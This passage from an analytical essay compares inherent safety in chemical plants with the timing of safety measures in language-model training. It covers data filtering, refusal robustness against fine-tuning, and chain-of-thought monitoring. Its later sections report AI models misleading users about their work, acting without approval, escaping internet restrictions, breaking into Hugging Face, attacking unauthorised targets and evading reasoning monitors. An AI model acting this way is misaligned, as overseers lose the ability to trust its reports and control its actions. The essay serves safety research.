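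Another concern is that a change may move risk elsewhere. A company that substitutes a chemical or redesigns a process may introduce a hazard that its review did not recognise. However, the 2024 rule required only practicable measures, and EPA accepts that deciding what is practicable includes weighing trade-offs, so an owner could reject an option that made another risk worse. This does not protect against hazards that nobody suspects, as with CFCs, but a company can make that kind of mistake without a legal requirement too.

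EPA adds that a design that is safer against equipment failure may be less safe against an earthquake or sabotage, so companies may not know how to comply. This resembles the older objection that engineers have no agreed measure of inherent safety. California's rule does not use a score, but regulators and companies are left to argue over what is "feasible" in each case.

Finally, EPA says that owners are in the best position to decide whether a safer technology suits their plant. They do know their plants best, but most of the people a toxic release would harm live outside the fence, and owners don't always use what they know, as the history of the Institute plant suggests.

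The refineries that use HF are a good test of these arguments. EPA accepts that safer alternatives work, but says that replacing or modifying a unit could cost $50 million to $900 million. It also found that six of the 43 refineries accounted for 89% of the group's accident costs, and concluded that most refineries were managing the risk well. Past accident costs are weak evidence about HF, because the main danger is a large toxic cloud over a neighbourhood, and even a badly managed refinery can go decades without one.

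EPA would rather inspect plants that have had accidents and require changes through enforcement. A past accident is one of the best predictors of another, so this is a sensible way to target effort. But the agency would step in after the hazard has been built and has caused harm.

### European guidance

European regulators recommended inherent safety for years without enforcing it, and the interviews from that period suggest that the recommendations did not make early searches for alternatives routine.

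No one has surveyed companies in Contra Costa or New Jersey in the same way, so we can't conclude that a legal duty works better. British law was also stricter in one respect, because the ALARP test can oblige a company to adopt a safer option as well as consider it. But an owner who waits until the plant is built can argue that rebuilding would cost too much.

### Whether any rule reaches the concept stage

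California's refinery rule and the Contra Costa ordinance deal mainly with plants that are already running, as did the 2024 federal rule. The 2026 proposal would move the duty to the design of new processes, in any industry that has processes in the program's strictest level. Companies would have to consider inherently safer options first, then passive, active and procedural ones, and document what they found. EPA cites the National Research Council's view that the best opportunities come early, but EPA thinks many options may be practicable later.

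This is closer to what Kletz wanted, but the duty could still come after the main decisions. The review would remain part of the rules on process hazard analysis, which companies usually do once they have detailed drawings. EPA says it should happen "during the design phase", which could mean the choice of route or the layout of the pipes. The rule also covers only processes that hold enough of a listed substance, so by the time a company knows it is covered, it may have settled on the chemistry. A company that finds a route without listed substances escapes the rule, which gives it an incentive to look early.

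The proposal would cover only processes that start operating at least three years after the rule takes effect. A plant being designed now could start up before then and never need a review.

Companies would not have to adopt anything, or even assess whether the options were practicable. EPA argues that for existing plants a practicability assessment without adoption would bring no benefit. A review alone would probably do more for a new process, because options are cheap early in design and a company that finds one has its own reasons to use it. EPA noted in 1995 that, according to industry, such reviews were often already part of design. If so, the rule would change little at those companies, but the surveys suggest that many others had no such review.

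EPA estimates that the new reviews would cost $8.8 million a year. It also proposes to collect data on which kinds of safer design companies considered, which they adopted, and why they rejected the others. These records would be useful even if the rule changed few designs, because they would include rejected options as well as adopted ones.

### Honeywell's move to earlier reviews

A company can also move its reviews to an earlier stage without being required to. *Incorporating Inherently Safer Technology into a Corporate Risk Management Program* (Downes, Prior and colleagues, 2020) describes how the American manufacturer Honeywell did this over more than ten years. According to the paper, Honeywell made the change because automatic safety systems were expensive to install and maintain, and because some newer products needed higher temperatures and pressures, so a leak could release more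 material. The safety engineers could not change the reaction conditions themselves, so they went to the research department.

Honeywell had begun with a long checklist for hazard analyses of new projects and existing plants, based partly on the Center for Chemical Process Safety's questions. It had "very limited success". The list was too long to repeat for every part of a plant, and its first question was whether the hazardous product or process was necessary at all, to which nobody was likely to answer no by that stage.

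The company then trained its designers and moved the review to the point where engineers had only a block diagram or a simple flowsheet. It also required teams to recommend an inherently safer option for at least 10% of the hazards with the worst possible consequences, though it did not promise to adopt those options. A target like this can encourage token suggestions, but Downes and colleagues say it got engineers thinking about how to reduce hazards. In one project, engineers built the reboiler, which heats the liquid at the bottom of a distillation column, into the column. This eliminated a large, hot, high-pressure pipe that had contributed much of the calculated risk.

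Honeywell later extended the reviews to research and development. After holding a workshop where 20 chemists and engineers worked through three active projects, it split the checklist in two. Chemists looking for new reactions now answer questions only about substituting materials and moderating conditions. The teams that scale up the reactions consider all four principles. In one case, researchers found a catalyst that gave the same yield at a much lower temperature, so the company could use a cheaper metal and thinner vessel walls.

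The new catalyst changed the conditions of the reaction, whereas the built-in reboiler only removed a possible leak point. The argument for early reviews predicts this difference, but the company's own staff chose which two examples to publish. For 2019 they report more than 100 "considerations" of inherently safer technology across about 20 projects, but not how many the company adopted. They estimate that the work took perhaps 50 days of staff time and are confident that it paid for itself more than ten times over, though they admit that this is hard to quantify.

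Honeywell also found a use for reviews at existing plants. One site wanted to save labour by automatically feeding a reactor built about 20 years earlier, bypassing its small feed vessels. Each vessel held so little raw material that even a runaway reaction could not exceed the reactor's pressure limit. Nobody remembered that this was why the vessels were there, and neither the drawings nor the HAZOP recorded it. An inherent safety review early in the project revealed the reason in time, and Honeywell learned to record such features in its hazard reviews.

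## Experiments on when safety measures enter the training of language models

Honeywell carried out each project once, so it cannot know how its projects would have turned out without early reviews. No chemical company builds the same plant three times to compare dates for a safety review, but researchers who train language models, the programs behind chatbots, can make a similar comparison. A model is a file of numbers, called parameters, that a computer sets by following a fixed recipe. Researchers can repeat the recipe with the same design and the same ordinary text, changing only when a safety measure begins. They can also copy a half-trained model, continue training the copies in different ways, and attack each one without hurting anybody.

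Training has stages, as a plant project does. In pretraining, the first and largest, a model processes an enormous amount of text and adjusts its parameters to better predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Some developers end pretraining with a short stretch of higher-quality text, called midtraining. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour, for instance with sample conversations in which an assistant refuses a dangerous request. Anyone who has the parameters can train the model further afterwards. This is called fine-tuning, and it can weaken the refusals even when the new training data has nothing to do with safety.

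Teaching a model to refuse in post-training resembles add-on protection, since the model may still know how to do what it refuses to do. Leaving dangerous text out of pretraining is closer to inherently safer design, because the model never gains the knowledge. Teaching refusals during pretraining is more like installing a plant's alarms sooner, so an early measure is not necessarily an inherent one.

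### Measures that start at 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. They introduced the same set of safety measures at the start, after 20% of the tokens, or after 60%. In a fourth run, they used only safe text and never introduced the measures.

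The measures came from an earlier project by several of the same researchers. A separate language model had rewritten harmful passages to keep the useful facts but explain the danger. The worst passages became conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. In some runs the researchers also scattered a warning marker through harmful text, so that the model being trained would learn to associate the marker with such text.

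The marker allows a safety-aware way of generating text, which the researchers call SafeBeam. The computer drafts ten continuations of a reply at once and repeatedly discards the half in which the model is most likely to produce the marker next. In ordinary decoding, the computer picks each token at random from the few that the model considers most likely.

The table shows which starting point gave the safest model in each test. In every row but the last, the test measured how often a model complied with harmful requests.

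| Model | Ordinary decoding | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning (post-training on sample conversations) | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further training on school mathematics | 20%, or 0% and 20% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning, against automatically generated attack text | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The abstract and the detailed results differ slightly on the models fine-tuned on mathematics. In the abstract, Sam and colleagues write that a start at 20% to 60% often gives the strongest robustness, with the clearest benefits after this kind of fine-tuning. But they credit starts at 0% or 20% in the caption to the figure for these models, and name 20% in the text. All three statements support the 20% start but no other, so the case for waiting until 60% is weak if someone will fine-tune the model.

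Starting the measures later also meant that they covered fewer tokens. They were in place for all 600 billion tokens in the first run, for 480 billion in the second and for 240 billion in the third. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that safety did not rise steadily with the amount. That rules out the simplest explanation, that more is always better, but the results would look the same if a model did best with 240 to 480 billion tokens under the measures, whenever it read them.

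The experiment is also narrower than its title suggests. The models that started the safety measures later read only safe text until then. No run began with ordinary web text and added the measures afterwards, which would be the closest match to a plant that gets its protection late. The researchers compared when to introduce a model to harmful subjects, and found that teaching it some general language first may help. They suggest that a model with a firm grasp of language can absorb safety lessons more deeply, but they did not test this explanation.

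Starting early had some clear benefits and no visible drawbacks. The run that began at 0% averaged 37.2% across seven tests of general ability, compared with 35.6% for the run that began at 60%. It also answered slightly more harmless questions under ordinary decoding. The researchers could distinguish safe from harmful text most easily using the internal activity of models trained with the warning marker from the beginning. This probably explains why SafeBeam worked best with those models in most of the tests.

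The spread in the results comes from repeatedly sampling answers, since the SafeBeam results have no spread. It therefore gives little indication of how much two models trained in the same way would differ. Small gaps between starting points could be due to chance.

### Equal doses, early and late

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tested the timing of an intervention while holding its amount fixed. They wrote a set of principles for an assistant, which they call a constitution, and had another model write short first-person comments judging the content of about 10% of the pretraining documents by those principles. One run included the comments throughout pretraining, and another included them only during midtraining. Both runs used exactly the same tokens, and all models had identical post-training.

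In 3-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens of text, the early comments instilled values better than the late ones. The early model scored 14 percentage points higher than the late model on the harder questions about the constitution. On moral dilemmas that no training document had targeted, it chose the risky option 19 points less often. The late model did no better on these dilemmas than a model trained without the comments.

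The ranking changed for jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals, where the late model did as well as the early one or slightly better. The researchers suggest that recent exposure strengthens refusals, much as people remember best what they have just learned.

A smaller pair of models, with 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, showed much smaller gaps of about 4 points on the dilemmas and 7 on the hard questions. The gain from starting early therefore seems to grow with size, but two sizes are weak evidence of a trend, and the larger models differed from the smaller ones in both parameter count and training text.

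Most of the early models' gain on the dilemmas vanished when Minder and colleagues used ordinary answers in post-training instead of answers in the style of the comments. They also trained the finished models on 60,000 samples of educational chemistry text. The share of harmful requests that succeeded on one benchmark then rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and starting early gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the share back to about 2%. The early models kept their lead on values.

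A larger study found much less reason to start early. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and added invented documents, such as news articles and film plots, in which AI systems resist temptation. They then asked the models to choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one. Before post-training, a model trained with the documents spread throughout picked the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without them.

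They repeated this with the documents only in midtraining, the last 9% of training before post-training, and again with the documents only in the last 1%. Before post-training, inserting the documents later had a larger effect. After post-training, the model that had read the documents throughout chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model that had read them only in the last 1%. The second model had seen about a tenth as many of the documents, so each one had a much larger effect. A developer could also add the documents to a finished base model instead of training a new one, which fits Hendershot's view that it is never too late.

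The two studies tested different things, so their results do not flatly contradict each other. Tice and colleagues had generated documents about similar scenarios for most of their questions, while Minder and colleagues used dilemmas unlike anything in the comments. Safety material introduced late in training may be enough for situations that resemble it but not for unfamiliar ones. Against this explanation, the documents also helped on 1,503 questions for which Tice and colleagues had generated none, although they report this for the model trained on the documents throughout. The studies also differed in post-training, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

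Both studies relied on multiple-choice questions. A small model's answers show its tendencies, but not how a capable model would act with real tools on a long task.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

The experiments so far mostly train a model to behave well around material it has read about. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop a model from learning the material at all. They were mainly concerned with open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters. Once that happens, nobody can recall the copies or stop people from training them further.

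The researchers chose fairly harmless biology knowledge to stand in for the knowledge behind biological weapons. A program searched the pretraining text for terms from a list. In the strictest version, it discarded every document that contained two or more of them, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A less strict version used a second program in the last stage of training to keep documents that the term search had wrongly flagged. This two-step method took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of the remaining text.

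They compared these models with an unfiltered one that had undergone circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a forbidden subject. Before anyone tampered with the models, both approaches suppressed the knowledge about equally well and neither did much harm to general ability, so a developer who tested only the finished models would have had little reason to prefer one.

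The two approaches differed once the models were trained further. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text from the forbidden subject, where a step is one adjustment of the parameters. According to O'Brien and colleagues, this is more than ten times what the post-training methods could withstand. Even training on unrelated encyclopaedia text soon undid circuit breaking, while the filtered models' knowledge of the subject did not change. A company that adapted a model to its own documents could therefore switch off a post-training safeguard without meaning to.

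The resistance is modest in absolute terms. The 300 million tokens are about one for every 1,800 the model read in training, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think good data may be harder to get than more training steps. The benchmark they used, with its accompanying text, cost its makers over $200,000, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. They did not measure how much that would slow an attacker.

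Filtering also did not stop a model from using information supplied in its prompt. The filtered models did well when a test question came with a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, so the two methods worked best together, but no combination worked against further training and supplied passages at the same time. Similarly, a plant that has stopped storing chlorine is still at risk if anyone can have some delivered.

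The comparison also changes two things at once. Filtering happens before circuit breaking, and it withholds the knowledge, while circuit breaking tries to block its use. The study is strong evidence for removing a hazard over controlling it, but weaker evidence about timing. For knowledge, though, the kind of measure and its timing are hard to separate, since a developer cannot leave out a document that the model has already been trained on.

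### Finer filters

Filtering out whole documents is imprecise, because a travel article can contain a single medical sentence. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) built a filter that removes individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while keeping knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters.

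For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced ability in biology less than filtering documents did. The effect of filtering also grew with model size. An unfiltered model could match the largest token-filtered models at predicting medical text with less than 1/7,000 of the computing, and the largest document-filtered models with about 1/30. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored at about the level of chance.

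The factor of 7,000 describes how little the model learned in pretraining, not how hard it is to teach afterwards. A model that reads fluent English and knows some biology learns medicine much faster than one that starts from nothing. When Rathi and Radford trained the largest models on medical papers until they caught up with the unfiltered model, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as much text as one that had gone through unlearning, a post-training method for erasing a subject. The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much.

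Restoring larger models also took less further training as a share of their pretraining. This was true of both filtering and unlearning, though the unlearned models deteriorated faster. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled a small share of tokens, filtering became much less effective, and they could make up for a poor filter only by removing more text and training larger models.

The researchers found that filtering achieves most of its effect early, so a developer could later train the missing knowledge back into a version for trusted users at a reasonable cost. They say the same step would still be expensive for an outsider.

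### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Filters miss some of the text they are meant to remove, and a model can learn some of a subject from what remains. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added a second measure to filtering. They removed the most medical 20% of the text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used part of the removed text to adjust the model once so that it became worse at predicting medical documents.

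Resistance was measured as the number of tokens of medical papers needed to bring a model's error on such papers down to that of an unfiltered model. For models with 1.03 billion parameters, the number was 0.10 million for document filtering alone, 0.15 million for unlearning after pretraining, 0.23 million for token filtering, and 2.09 million for suppression. Suppression therefore took about 20 times as many tokens to undo as document filtering, but only three times as many in the smallest models, which had 113 million parameters.

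In the largest model, suppression raised the error on biology questions by 0.59 and on general questions by 0.16, compared with an unfiltered model. Document filtering alone raised them by 0.44 and 0.03. Unlearning and token filtering raised the error on biology questions more than suppression did, and the error on general questions by about the same amount. The researchers also used a gentler setting for the largest model than for the others, so the growth from 13.5 times at 521 million parameters to 20 times at 1.03 billion was not measured under the same setting.

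Every model's protection eventually failed under attack. The 2.09 million tokens are about 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data, and after the longest attack that model was no better protected on medical exam questions than the token-filtered model. The figures are also far below the 300 million tokens in the study by O'Brien and colleagues, but the two studies used different endpoints. Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens until a model could predict medical prose as well as the unfiltered one, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether it could answer questions. A model can probably pick up a field's style and vocabulary long before it learns the facts.

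Glarou and Jaggi used the same three starting points as Sam and colleagues, but gave each run the same number of suppression steps and kept the damage to general ability roughly equal. The table shows resistance as a multiple of what document filtering alone achieved. The biology columns show the added error on biology questions.

| Parameters | Resistance, start at 0% | Start at 20% | Start at 60% | Biology error, start at 0% | Start at 60% |
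|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 3.05 | 3.01 | 3.67 | 1.01 | 1.18 |
| 224 million | 4.07 | 6.11 | 6.78 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| 521 million | 13.53 | Not reported | 16.01 | 0.70 | 1.02 |

The latest start gave the most resistance at every model size but also did the most harm to biology. Glarou and Jaggi conclude that an early start becomes more attractive as models grow, and note that at 521 million parameters the early start kept about 85% of the late start's resistance. By the same calculation, it kept 83% in the smallest models and only 60% in the middle ones, so the resistance figures show no steady trend. The harm to biology avoided by starting early fits their conclusion better, as it rose with model size from 0.17 to 0.23 to 0.32.

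All three starting points lie inside pretraining, and moving between them changed the resistance by two-thirds at most. Waiting until after pretraining made a much larger difference. At 521 million parameters, unlearning afterwards gave a multiple of only 1.4. Unlearning is a different technique, so timing may not account for the whole gap, but choosing between 0% and 60% would still matter far less to a developer than choosing between suppressing the subject in pretraining and unlearning it later.

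### Models that have never seen harmful text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found evidence that removing toxic text before pretraining does not always give the safest model. They trained models on text with different amounts of toxic language. Models trained on more of it produced more toxic text at first, but they were also better at recognising it, and standard corrections in post-training worked better on them. Beyond a certain amount, more toxic text could make the models harder to correct.

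Sam and colleagues cite this work as a reason to expect that models trained without harmful text will comply more readily with harmful requests. The original study was only about toxic language, but Sam and colleagues' own results support this broader claim. Immediately after pretraining, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four under ordinary decoding.

Tice and colleagues saw something similar when they added documents about misbehaving AI systems to the training data. Before post-training, the model trained on these documents did worse than the untreated model on the questions they covered. After post-training, it did better than the untreated model but still worse than the model trained on documents about well-behaved systems. The researchers suggest that post-training can correct a bad behavior more easily if the earlier training data included many examples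 of it.

O'Brien and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these results with their own by distinguishing knowledge, such as a technical fact found in few documents, from propensities, such as rudeness or a readiness to help with anything. A model cannot easily reconstruct a precise fact it has never read, much as a plant with no chlorine cannot release chlorine, however its operators behave. But a model can put together an insult from ordinary words, so removing bad examples from its training data may leave the propensity in place and take away the model's ability to recognise it.

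They present this as speculation, and it fits most of the evidence. When they tested models from an earlier project that had filtered out harmful text in general, filtering did not consistently make the models more resistant to further training. Rathi and Radford's results also fit. After the same training to refuse medical questions, their token-filtered models refused them twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing many more ordinary questions. A model can apparently learn to refuse questions about a subject filtered from its training data by detecting unfamiliar words. This control was crude, though, because the filtered models were poor at distinguishing branches of medicine. The document-filtered models did badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

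The distinction means that the best time for a developer to introduce a safety measure depends on its purpose. Dangerous facts are best left out of training from the start. Teaching a model how to behave may require some bad examples, and the experiments gave conflicting results on when to introduce them.

### From small models to the largest ones

The models in these experiments have between 61 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and Tice and colleagues describe even theirs as orders of magnitude smaller than the largest commercial models. Small models can still show that a mechanism exists. If further training on an encyclopaedia can undo a post-training safeguard in a model with 6.9 billion parameters, developers of larger models have good reason to test for the same weakness. Three separate groups, working with different subjects and model sizes, found that filtering or suppression in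 pretraining lasted longer than removal afterwards, and this result is the most likely to hold for larger models.

The best starting point is much less likely to carry over, because it varied within the experiments with how the model generated text, whether the test concerned values or refusals, and the model's size. Minder and colleagues would have seen little advantage on moral dilemmas from an early start if they had stopped at models with 1.7 billion parameters, the size of every model that Sam and colleagues trained.

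Filtering might also work better as models grow, but only up to a point, and then lose some of those gains. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a forbidden subject from the few passages that slip through a filter, or from a handful of examples that a user supplies. They recommend testing this with experiments on models larger than 7 billion parameters.

The largest developers also do far more training after pretraining than these experiments did. Minder and colleagues note that some of them already use about as much computing for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, as for pretraining. The models in these experiments had no reinforcement learning. Large amounts of it might weaken the effects of pretraining or build on them.

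Many of the gaps in these experiments are due to cost. Tice and colleagues estimate that each of their training runs took about 20,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, and say they could not afford to repeat runs to measure how much results vary by chance. Testing three starting points with three runs each would take 180,000 chip-hours at that size, a large expense for a university group though not for the companies that train the biggest models.

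## Early commitments in AI development that are hard to reverse

The companies that train the largest models make the same kinds of choices as the researchers in these experiments, but they usually make each one once and then build a product on the result. They first choose the architecture, which is how a model's layers are arranged and how information moves between them. Then they select the pretraining data, and later the tasks and rewards for reinforcement learning. They connect the model to tools such as a web browser during later training and again at release, and some also publish the parameters. Except for publication, the earliest choices are usually the hardest to undo.

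| Choice | What it takes to undo | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A new pretraining run | OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips |
| Pretraining data | Further training to add a subject, perhaps a new run to remove one | OpenAI filtered the data for GPT-5 |
| Reinforcement learning | Going back to an earlier copy and training again | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and hoped to reuse its base model |
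| Connection to tools | Disconnecting them | OpenAI cut off internet access for models in training |
| Publishing the parameters | Impossible to undo | OpenAI delayed an open-weight model in 2025 |

OpenAI called the training run that produced Astra its largest ever, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Axios does not report how long the run lasted, so its cost is unclear, but a company would need a very strong reason to repeat the run. A large change to a trained model's architecture means starting again, though engineers can sometimes make a small change and continue training.

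A developer can fairly easily teach a model a subject that was missing from its pretraining data, but in experiments, further training quickly undid attempts to remove a subject after pretraining. OpenAI reports that it filtered the training data of GPT-5, its 2025 model, to reduce personal information and keep out harmful content.

Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can undo reinforcement learning by returning to an earlier copy. Redoing the reinforcement learning can still be expensive. Minder and colleagues noted that some companies use about as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, in which case repeating all of it would take about half the computing used to train the model.

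Disconnecting a tool from an AI model is simple, though it can delay other work. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped training its most powerful models after an agent (a model that uses tools to act by itself) found a gap in the restrictions on its internet access and queried a public chatbot, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted*. By mid-November, OpenAI had only recently resumed training, after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Disconnection is more disruptive after release, because customers buy these models to operate software and websites for them.

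Once a model's parameters are published, nobody can take them back. When OpenAI postponed an open-weight model in July 2025 for more safety tests, its head of research, Aidan Clark, explained, "This one can't be deprecated", meaning withdrawn (The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025)). A bill before the US Congress would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to an August 2026 article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, who supports it. A company that runs a model only on its own computers could comply, but one that had published the parameters could not control other people's copies.

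### Readable reasoning

Early choices can also cause a developer to lose a safety property that nobody set out to build. Most advanced models now write out their working, called the chain of thought, before they answer a difficult question. A second program, called a monitor, can read this text for signs that the model is about to do something harmful. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called this a new but fragile opportunity for safety. Developers had adopted the technique because it made models better at hard problems, much as makers of bulk chemicals adopted continuous reactors for their yields.

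The monitor is add-on protection because the model can still cause harm. Readable reasoning is more like the translucent wall of Kletz's tank, which lets the operator see the level without a gauge.

A transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, has to write down intermediate results to carry out a long chain of reasoning. Information passes up through a stack of layers to produce each token, and results from the upper layers can't go back down unless the model writes a token and then reads it along with the rest of the text. Suppose a model has 100 layers and each can do one step of reasoning. A problem with 1,000 sequential steps would take ten passes, so the model would have to write down at least nine intermediate results.

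People can usually read those results because the model learned to write from human text. But Korbak and colleagues stress that readable text does not guarantee safety. Some of the reasoning may never appear in the text, and some harmful acts need very little reasoning, so a monitor may find nothing wrong even when the model is harmful.

They also describe several ways developers could lose this readability. Reinforcement learning usually rewards only correct answers, so it does nothing to keep a model's reasoning in plain English, and in earlier experiments models drifted away from it. If developers reward the reasoning for looking tidy or harmless, it may stop reflecting how the model reaches its decisions. Rewards for the final answer can have a similar effect, because many of the same parameters produce both the reasoning and the answer. An architecture that lets a model reason at length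 in numbers instead of text could remove the need for a chain of thought.

If reinforcement learning makes a model's reasoning less readable, a developer can go back to an earlier copy, as Korbak and colleagues suggested. This doesn't work if the architecture is the cause, because every saved copy has the same problem. Korbak and colleagues therefore asked developers to consider whether to proceed with an architecture that lacks readable reasoning, and to explain the decision in the model's system card, the safety report published with it. They also thought a small loss of readability might be worth accepting if supervising the reasoning made a model behave much better.

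Weighing a loss of chain-of-thought monitorability requires a way to measure it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scoring whether a reader can follow the reasoning and whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Any capable language model can do the scoring from a standard prompt, so it is practical to repeat throughout training. However, the scoring model may find text clear that a person would not.

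### The looped layers in GPT-6 Astra

Just before Astra came out, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used a looped design in part of the model. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...*, explains that the computer feeds information through the same block of layers several times before the model writes anything. In the invented model above, if half of the 100 layers ran ten times in each pass, one pass would cover 50 + 500 = 550 steps. The 1,000-step problem would then need two passes and only one written intermediate result.

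Kahn reports that, in some studies, looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing. If those results hold, a company that keeps the ordinary design needs two to ten times as much computing for the same performance. Hidden reasoning also makes a model harder to copy, because competitors can train their own models on reasoning steps that a model writes out.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to have crossed one of the industry's few red lines. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the paper by Korbak and colleagues, replied that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring the chain of thought. He and his colleagues said they had limited the looping so that Astra's reasoning stayed legible. Pachocki promised more details of the architecture later, but outsiders could not check the claim at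 the time.

Several critics worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. If other companies adopt loops and extend them, any company that wants readable reasoning will have higher costs than its competitors. This would be a form of lock-in, even though each company could choose a different architecture for its next model. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs a forecasting group and also co-authored the 2025 paper, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. A standard could remove the competitive disadvantage, but only if the companies that save the most from looping also followed it.

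In OpenAI's tests, Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the system card calls the fall in monitorability "substantial". OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid reasoning in unrelated text, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol in the tests.

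The overview does not identify the cause of the loss, and the cause affects whether OpenAI can reverse it. OpenAI could fix a problem from reinforcement learning by retraining from an earlier copy, but fixing a problem with the loops would require pretraining a new model. Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. One possible reason is that more capable models need to write less down, which a developer could reverse only by giving up some capability. To separate these causes, OpenAI could train two smaller models in the same way, one with loops and one without, and compare how easy they are to monitor.

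In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network think tank, told Kahn that reading the agents' chains of thought was one of only a few ways investigators could piece together what happened. In August OpenAI paused training for two weeks and expanded its monitoring, including of the chain of thought (Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026)). The company had previously monitored only the "highest risk workloads" closely. Within weeks it released a model on which chain-of-thought monitoring worked less well.

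In November OpenAI reported that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, evaded such monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. The blogger thezvi quotes this in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and concludes that OpenAI has no plan to fix the problem. That goes too far, since OpenAI calls preserving monitorability a core goal of its research. Still, monitorability has worsened in two successive releases.

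### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it had shelved the release. The model wrote better than its predecessor and could handle complex jobs by itself. According to Digital Trends, it also sometimes misled users about what it had done, carried on with tasks without checking with them, and used outside tools when this could be risky. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

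OpenAI found the problem in late tests, when the model was nearly ready for customers. Finding a problem that late in a chemical plant project would be expensive. But OpenAI hoped to reuse the base model for later versions, and it released GPT-6.2 on 17 November, seven weeks after the announcement. It could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, whereas a company that delays its first plant for a new product has none of that product to sell.

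On this evidence, shelving GPT-6.1 was a fairly easy correction, but perhaps an incomplete one. According to the passages that thezvi quotes from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers and users intend), but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. Poor reporting to users was one of OpenAI's stated reasons for shelving GPT-6.1. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra doesn't show how much GPT-6.2 improved on the shelved model. Bloomberg does not report whether GPT-6.2 uses the shelved model's base.

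Behaviour can change a lot between versions, in either direction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, of whether a model exceeds its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked unauthorised targets 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI designed the test and ran it after the incident, so a score of zero may not carry over to other situations. Then GPT-6.1 fell short on staying within its authorised scope. If later training can improve behaviour this quickly, it can also make it worse, so each new version needs its own tests.

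Reusing a base model also means keeping its architecture and pretraining data. This can be sensible, just as the owner of an acetone cyanohydrin plant could reasonably keep running a process that nobody would choose for a new plant. But if a fault comes from the base model, it may return in later versions. OpenAI was still investigating the cause of the fault in GPT-6.1 when it shelved the model. The case shows that a developer can discard the last stages of training without losing much, but it is not evidence about how much a developer would lose by discarding an architecture.

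### When developers review safety

A review can influence a model's architecture or data only if it takes place before pretraining. Most published policies schedule reviews later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of three developers' policies by the research organisation METR, reports that evaluations typically happen during training, before deployment and after deployment. These evaluations are meant to find everything a model can do, so they require a model to test, much as a HAZOP requires detailed drawings.

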